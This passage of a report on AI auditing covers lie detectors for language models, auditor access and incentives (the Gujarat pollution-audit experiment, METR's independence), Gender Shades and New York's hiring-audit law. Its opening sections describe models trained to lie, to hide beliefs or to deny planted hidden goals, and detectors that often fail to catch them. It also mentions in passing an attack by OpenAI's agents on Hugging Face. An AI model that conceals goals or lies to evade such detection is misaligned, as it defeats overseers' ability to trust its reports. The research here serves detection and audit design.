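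With full access and 3,000 training replies, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On Llama, they scored 0.81 for false self-descriptions but 0.49 for deliberately wrong choices, which is no better than guessing. More access sometimes hurt, since text and word probabilities alone had scored 0.57 for those wrong choices. In other cases it helped a great deal, raising the score on Qwen for false denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87. Training on more instructed lies slightly lowered the average score on new kinds, from 0.70 with 100 replies to 0.67 with 3,000.

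This is probably because a detector learns whatever distinguishes the lies in its training examples, which may have little to do with lying. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and then recognised lies about science or history perfectly. But every lie in the experiment followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the game instead of the lies.

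Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found the same problem in the false denials of knowledge. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this set are some version of "I don't know". A rule that flags every such reply scores 0.916 without using the model's internals. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only identically worded replies, some true and some false. Detectors built by having the model play honest and dishonest characters then did no better on Llama than random combinations of its activations. Another detector, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the true denials from the false ones on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

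A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still be of little use for judging single replies. Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Even at that 47% rate, if 1 reply in 100 were a lie, only about one in three flagged replies would actually be lies.

Lies that a model learns in training are even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that the models knew the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that used activations or word probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were told to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the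 models trained to hide something.

More varied training examples might solve this, but the evidence conflicts. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise half of the lie types in their collection. The models scored 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, and combining more datasets didn't help. A stronger model changed about a quarter of the candidate labels when it checked them, so some apparent failures may be labelling errors. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A probe trained on every kind of lie in the study did well on all of them, although narrower probes had failed on several. Because the probe was tested only on kinds of lie it had trained on, the result doesn't show that it would catch an unfamiliar one.

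Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best evidence that varied training examples improve detectors. They trained detectors on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, mostly with falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. They tested the detectors on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one was telling the truth. The denials looked the same, and the written reasoning had been removed. The best detector still scored 0.995, in a setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had mostly failed. That detector also read several layers and many words at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the varied examples. The hidden goals were planted, so goals that arise naturally may be harder to detect.

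### What an auditor can ask for instead

The theory section described a program that marks hospital referrals as urgent. An auditor who wants to know whether it favours men doesn't need to see inside it and should ask for more queries. The margin of error on the gap between the shares of men and women marked urgent can be as large as 20 percentage points with 50 of each, but is at most 2 points with 5,000 of each.

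If the auditor suspects that the company is swapping the model's answers, sending more queries through the same channel won't help. The model's raw scores would reveal the swapping if it was done carelessly. Otherwise, the auditor needs access to the model's internal layers or evidence from another source, such as answers collected through ordinary customer accounts.

The third problem arises with Larch's assistant. If it tells a doctor that a patient has no recorded allergies, the auditor can request the patient's record and have a strong language model check the statement against it, which requires no activations. If the assistant says only that it doesn't know something, a reader can still make an informed guess about whether that is true, because language models tend to be able to answer the same questions. EleutherAI tested this with 120 identical replies of "I don't know" to trivia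 questions, half of them false. Three judge models scored between 0.66 and 0.76 by using their own knowledge.

That method fails when the assistant denies something about itself. Suppose Larch trained it to favour one company's drugs, and it denies this when a doctor asks. An honest assistant without that training would give the same answer, so asking the question 3,000 times would not expose the lie. EleutherAI's judges did no better than chance on denials of this kind.

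The auditor can still test for the favouritism itself by comparing the assistant's recommendations across many patients. To check whether the assistant is knowingly lying about it, the auditor could ask for its written reasoning. A language model that read the reasoning of models Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie scored 0.82, though partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the truth. Larch could also supply a summary of one internal layer, or run the auditor's detector on its own computers and return the scores, if the auditor can verify that it did so honestly. If Larch refuses all of this, the auditor cannot determine whether the assistant is lying, even with more queries or computing power, and should say so in the report.

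Training records might settle it, since they could contain the examples that taught the assistant to prefer those drugs. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to documents, logs or retraining, and they did not let the auditor choose each question based on earlier answers. So their curves can't show how many queries, if any, would have achieved the same result as the fine-tuning that made a copy of Larch's model write out 140 patient letters.

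Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. A regulator could already do this fairly well for audits that measure gaps between groups. Any fixed minimum for audits that detect lies would be largely a guess, because the right combination differed even among four models and most detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on.

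## Evidence from other industries on who picks and pays the auditor

Access and skill determine what an auditor can find, but the auditor must also be willing to report it. An auditor who hopes the client will hire them again has a reason to leave problems out of the report. The best evidence of how much this matters and how to prevent it comes from a randomised experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

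### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can lose it for a false report, and can't audit the same factory for more than three years running.

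Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

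The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
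3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also took surprise measurements at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution in both groups.

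Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke. They placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop in false reports. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, where the engineers found 14%.

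Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group about six months after the last audits. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the other group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

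Only the worst polluters responded, probably because the regulator's penalties made an honest audit a serious threat only to them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's electricity over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when the reading was below 1.5 times the limit.

### Which parts of the reform mattered

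The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It had too few factories to test them separately.

The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump in the other group. This suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Repeat measurements may also have had their own effect. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories under the old system too, presumably because they realised someone might check them there.

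Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient ones would get more work even if their fees came from a central pool. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the measurements. Higher pay alone would let auditors keep the extra money. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

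This is a problem for the proposal that AI developers pay into a common fund for assessments. The fund would change who pays, but assessors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if each developer picked its own assessor.

The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300, by a tentative estimate. The reform lasted only two years, and the results might have faded if the engineers had begun to collude with the auditors. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that outside audits can work, and that the terms auditors work under can matter more than who they are.

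### Accountants, rating agencies and aircraft

In financial auditing, as in the old system in Gujarat, companies pick and pay their own auditors, and the best-known failures fit the same explanation. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. According to Brundage and colleagues, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore stood to lose more than twice its audit fee if it upset Enron, and it was auditing work that it had helped design. Brundage and colleagues also say that dependence on large clients distorted auditors' incentives in the case of Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

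After Enron, the United States restricted the consulting services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, which shows that inspection uncovers bad audits but has not ended them.

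Scandals are weak evidence about causes, because nobody knows how many honest audits took place on the same terms. Credit ratings allow a better comparison, because some companies have ratings from both an agency they pay and one that investors pay. In a study of such companies that Duflo and colleagues cite, the two ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general made rating agencies agree to collect their fees upfront. An agency then gets paid even if the client dislikes the rating, but the client can still go elsewhere next time. OpenAI's policy that an assessor's pay never depends on the result has the same weakness, because OpenAI can still replace the assessor afterwards.

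The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of a regulator delegating its checks to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration let some Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf, and according to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. These employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing paid them and could affect their careers. An AI developer's internal auditors are in a similar position unless the board protects them.

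Commercial flying in rich countries is far safer than other forms of travel. Outside approval of new designs is part of the reason, along with flight tests, mandatory accident reports and decades of research, but nobody can say how much of the safety is due to the outside checks.

In computer security, companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems, and these testers can find critical holes that highly qualified employees missed. The client chooses and pays the testers, yet this often works, probably because a company suffers directly when someone hacks it and so wants to hear about the holes. A polluting factory, by contrast, passes most of the harm to its neighbours. By the same reasoning, Larch could probably hire an honest auditor to look for faults that would drive customers away, but it has less reason to want bad news about harm to people who aren't its customers.

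### How well the comparison fits AI

Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, so two teams that measure the same chimney should get similar results. Accountants have detailed rules for what a company may count as income. AI safety has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues state that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing the most capable models, and that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability. The systems also change faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

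This makes it harder to check an auditor by repeating the work. If two evaluators disagree about how often a model cheats, one may be biased, or they may have set up their tests differently, as the experiments with Petri showed. A bonus for agreeing with the second evaluator might only encourage the first to copy the second's methods.

Some claims are specific enough to check in this way. A second firm could rerun a random fifth of the requests behind Larch's refusal rate and grade the answers again. Whoever runs the scheme could also give evaluators models with planted faults, and pay them more for each fault they find and less for each sound model they flag.

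Random assignment requires enough auditors who can do each other's jobs. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models, and many organisations specialise in a single risk. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. For fields like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year.

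A more serious difference is that Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. About 30% still submitted nothing in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest factories seem to have been especially likely not to submit. Most outside evaluation of AI is voluntary, so the developer with the most to hide can decline it.

### How independent today's AI evaluators are

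Developers still choose their evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also said that METR would publish its results.

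This is much deeper access than most outsiders have had, and it should make it harder for a developer to limit an audit to convenient questions. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not dismiss the auditor assigned to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The risk of losing access gives even METR, which takes no fee, a reason to please the developer.

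Evaluators that charge a fee have few possible clients. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An evaluator that works only for the handful of leading AI developers could hardly stay below such a limit.

Donations can create conflicts too. METR and 11 other organisations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the members have close ties to the industry through wealthy donors, their foundations, and staff who move between evaluators and developers. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), objects that the standard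 overlooks recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers, treats family ties leniently, and allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Readers need to know about these stakes to judge whether an evaluator might be biased, though the stakes alone don't prove bias.

Personal ties became a public issue after METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked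 at a developer are well suited to evaluating its models.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These ties don't show that METR softened a finding, but independence rules in accounting apply even without proof of bias, because outsiders can rarely obtain it.

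The Gujarat experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the same auditors became more honest when their incentives changed. It is less informative about friendships and marriages, which a new contract can't alter. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an auditor. They would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical work on an audit, because experts are scarce, but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit.

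Government testers don't need a developer's money, but they answer to politicians. The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved, and that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

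Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. The reports show a risk to the centre's independence, but they do not show that anyone has changed a result.

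Gujarat also illustrates the risk of relying on government alone. The High Court introduced private audits there because people believed the regulator's own inspections had failed.

### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. The table compares them with the two main sources of money today, developers and donors.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Remaining problem |
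|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | It has the money and already needs the tests | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Donors | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | Donors may have stakes in AI companies, and the developer still controls access |
| Insurers | They lose money if an audit understates a risk | They care mainly about losses that their policies cover |
| A fund run by a regulator | The regulator can also assign the evaluator | Politicians may put pressure on the regulator |
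| Business customers | They need to know whether the product is safe to use | Each may wait for another to pay |
| A levy on the whole industry | No evaluator depends on a single client | The industry may influence whoever runs the fund |

Brundage and colleagues consider insurers and regulators especially promising. An insurer that covers Larch against claims from patients has good reason to want an accurate estimate of how often the assistant leaks their records, but much less reason to pay for research into a catastrophe that no policy covers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help more with ordinary business risks than with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most capable models.

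A regulator's fund comes closest to the reform in Gujarat, provided that the regulator also assigns the evaluators and has someone check their work. A levy could do the same if an independent body ran it. In either case, the body in charge would also need the power to make developers grant access, since they could still shut out an evaluator with secure funding. The later discussion of laws and standards covers proposals for a body to oversee AI auditors.

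Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these arrangements, because there is little evidence about how well they work. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Until a better arrangement is in place, they suggest smaller safeguards, such as publishing the terms of each audit and having the lead auditor sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

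## Audits of AI products in public use

Most of the arrangements described so far need the audited company to take part. Once a product is on sale, outsiders can test it without asking the company's permission. They choose what to test and what to publish, but they usually see only the product's outputs. Some laws make companies commission an audit. The auditor can then use records that no outsider has, but the company has more control over the result than it does when outsiders test the product.

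### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known audit done without the companies' consent. In 2017, the researchers tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled the face in a photograph "male" or "female". Any software developer could use these services through an API, so the audit required no special access.

Buolamwini and Gebru first needed suitable photographs. In one existing test collection, released by the US government, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. A service that mislabelled a third of these women and nobody else would have scored more than 98% on it. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie near opposite ends of the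 range of human skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection.

The services labelled 87.9% to 93.7% of faces correctly overall, but darker-skinned women accounted for well over half of each service's errors. Microsoft's service mislabelled 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

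The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces that each service mislabelled.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
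|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence because nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. But Kairos had publicly responded to the first audit, and its service still mislabelled more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Knowing about a competitor's errors was evidently not enough to make Kairos fix the same problem in its own service.

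IBM also tested the new version itself, on a replica of the researchers' collection, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. It counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%. The outside auditors, Raji and Buolamwini, counted every answer and measured 16.97%. A customer who used every answer would have had the higher error rate.

The repairs were also narrow. A company could have used the published paper to rebuild the collection of portraits and tune its software to them, so the new versions may have done less well on other photographs. Face software also does more than label faces as male or female. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 face-recognition programs, including how often they wrongly matched photographs of two different people. This error was 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American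 faces as for white faces, depending on the program.

### Why the outputs were enough

Black-box access was enough for *Gender Shades* because the audit tested only whether the services' answers were right. The researchers could establish the correct label from each politician's name, title and appearance. The services had only two possible answers, so nobody had to decide whether a reply was evasive or harmful. The researchers also suspected in advance which kinds of faces the services would misclassify, and could collect enough of them.

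The fault was also common. If a service mislabels 20.8% of darker-skinned women, an auditor who tests 13 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. To have the same chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 1,000 tests, an auditor would need to run about 3,000 tests.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine the cause of the errors from the outputs, and the companies gave few details of their methods and did not describe their training data. Poorer photographs from some African parliaments were one possible explanation, so the researchers looked separately at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's service mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Photo quality was therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, but the researchers couldn't tell whether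 the errors were due to dark skin itself or to facial features and styles that were rare in the training data. They didn't need to find out, because the companies had the data and could investigate.

A chatbot is harder to audit this way. Many of its answers have no agreed correct version, and people use it for so many purposes that an auditor has to guess which uses to examine. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent bias audits of language models have concentrated on high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection. The study instead sampled everyday activities to look for differences in how AI agents treat people. It also examined whether the kind of activity and the size of the difference explain which cases participants considered most important. This approach can find faults that a hiring audit would miss. It also tests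 an assumption behind many audits, that the largest measured gap is the one people most want fixed.

### How New York audits hiring software

Outsiders would struggle to repeat *Gender Shades* on hiring software because employers run the software inside their own recruitment process and hold the records of who applied and who advanced. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, therefore makes employers responsible for arranging audits. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

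The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often people from different groups advance:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job. The software advances 100 of the men (50%) and 60 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6, so women advance 60% as often as men. The auditor does the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

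Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. A ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't establish whether the practice illegally discriminates.

Some software gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score among all applicants. *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of this measure, argues that it can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11.

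Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results and that employers would then demand fairer software. By contrast, Illinois has directly prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and has required employers to give notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

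### Employers decide whether the law applies

New York's approach works only if applicants can find the audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for them in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

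These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same program. The first weights the program's score at 40% and an interview and written test at 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score and the interview at 50% each, so it doesn't need one, even if the program rejects the same people.

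An employer with no published audit might therefore have no such software, consider its software exempt, or have an audit that it hasn't made public. Outsiders can't tell whether the employer is complying, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. The researchers calculate that the fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring such a case, so a lawyer could reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

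The published results fit this explanation. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had withdrawn a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. That employer may have stopped using the software, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that employers are hiding bad audits. But the public sees only the audits that employers choose to release, so the nine low ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

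Wright and colleagues still think the law has done some good, mainly by making employers measure their results and consider whether they need the software. One company told them it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York.

### How a valid audit can be uninformative

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made a larger collection for *Auditing the Audits*, spending hundreds of hours gathering every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

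The 53% is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had more reports to examine.

Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The ratios exclude applicants with missing data, though the law requires auditors to disclose how many they left out.

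Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Let *a* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of them who advanced, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

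Suppose 40 of 100 women advanced, 50% of men advanced, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. The audit reports an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. If those 50 applicants were all women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 50 advanced, to 60%, if all of them did. The impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

Among the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a large share of results that an applicant can't rely on.

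The rules allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Selection rates for small groups can be unreliable, since one decision in a group of five applicants changes the rate by 20 percentage points. But Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. An auditor could instead publish the raw numbers with a warning, or combine several years of data.

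The data used in an audit may have little to do with the employer. If an employer has too few records, the auditor may use invented test data, and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to anyone's race or sex, so with enough of them the ratios will be close to 1.0 however the real software behaves.

The rules also let auditors pool records from several employers that use the same program. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same analyses of tools by the vendor HireVue. Each employer can set its own cut-off score, so pooled results may hide that one employer's cut-off excludes far more women than the others' cut-offs do. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

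Auditors also calculated the main measure differently. An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1.0, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the range of people covered among the law's problems, even though their company sells software for these audits.

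An employer can fully comply with the audit requirement using an audit that relies mostly on data about other companies' applicants, excludes everyone who didn't state their race, omits the smallest groups and measures results at a cut-off that nobody uses. Even if every figure is correct, an applicant would learn almost nothing about how this employer's software treats people like them. The applicant also has no comparable figures for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

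Some companies nevertheless present these audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias. One audit firm stated whether each tool had "passed", even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool.

### Who checks the audits

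The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had examined 32 companies with published audits and found one case of non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had published what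 they should. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that does audits under the law and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

The 17 are potential violations, and the department disputes that non-compliance is widespread. Still, a gap this large suggests that the department's reviewers missed a lot even with the documents in front of them. The 32 companies also came from lists researchers had compiled of employers with published audits, so the sample excluded any employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt or had kept a bad audit secret.

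The department depended mainly on complaints to find such employers, and hardly anyone complained. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's helpline with their own complaints. Most of the calls never reached the department, and the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to review audits more thoroughly, with technical help from another city agency, and to check whether employers renew them each year. But it declined to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified or to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, so the more thorough reviews will do little about employers that don't publish an audit.

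### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids some of New York's problems. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and platforms can't exempt themselves by describing their software differently. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company complies with all its duties under the Act. In accounting, that phrase means high but not absolute confidence.

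The Act, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), also requires the auditor to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. By contrast, New York's auditors can report a ratio of 0.6 without saying whether it is acceptable.

Large accountancy firms do much of this work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four reports from the first round of audits in 2024, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The public gets versions without the confidential material, so readers may see an auditor's conclusion without all the evidence for it.

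A clear verdict is useful only if the auditor has tested something that matters. Some of the Act's duties are easy to check. For example, platforms must offer users the option of recommendations that aren't based on profiling. An auditor can look for the option, switch it on and test whether the recommendations still follow the user's past behaviour. But a platform could pass this test while its default feed, which most people may never change, steers teenagers towards posts about extreme dieting.

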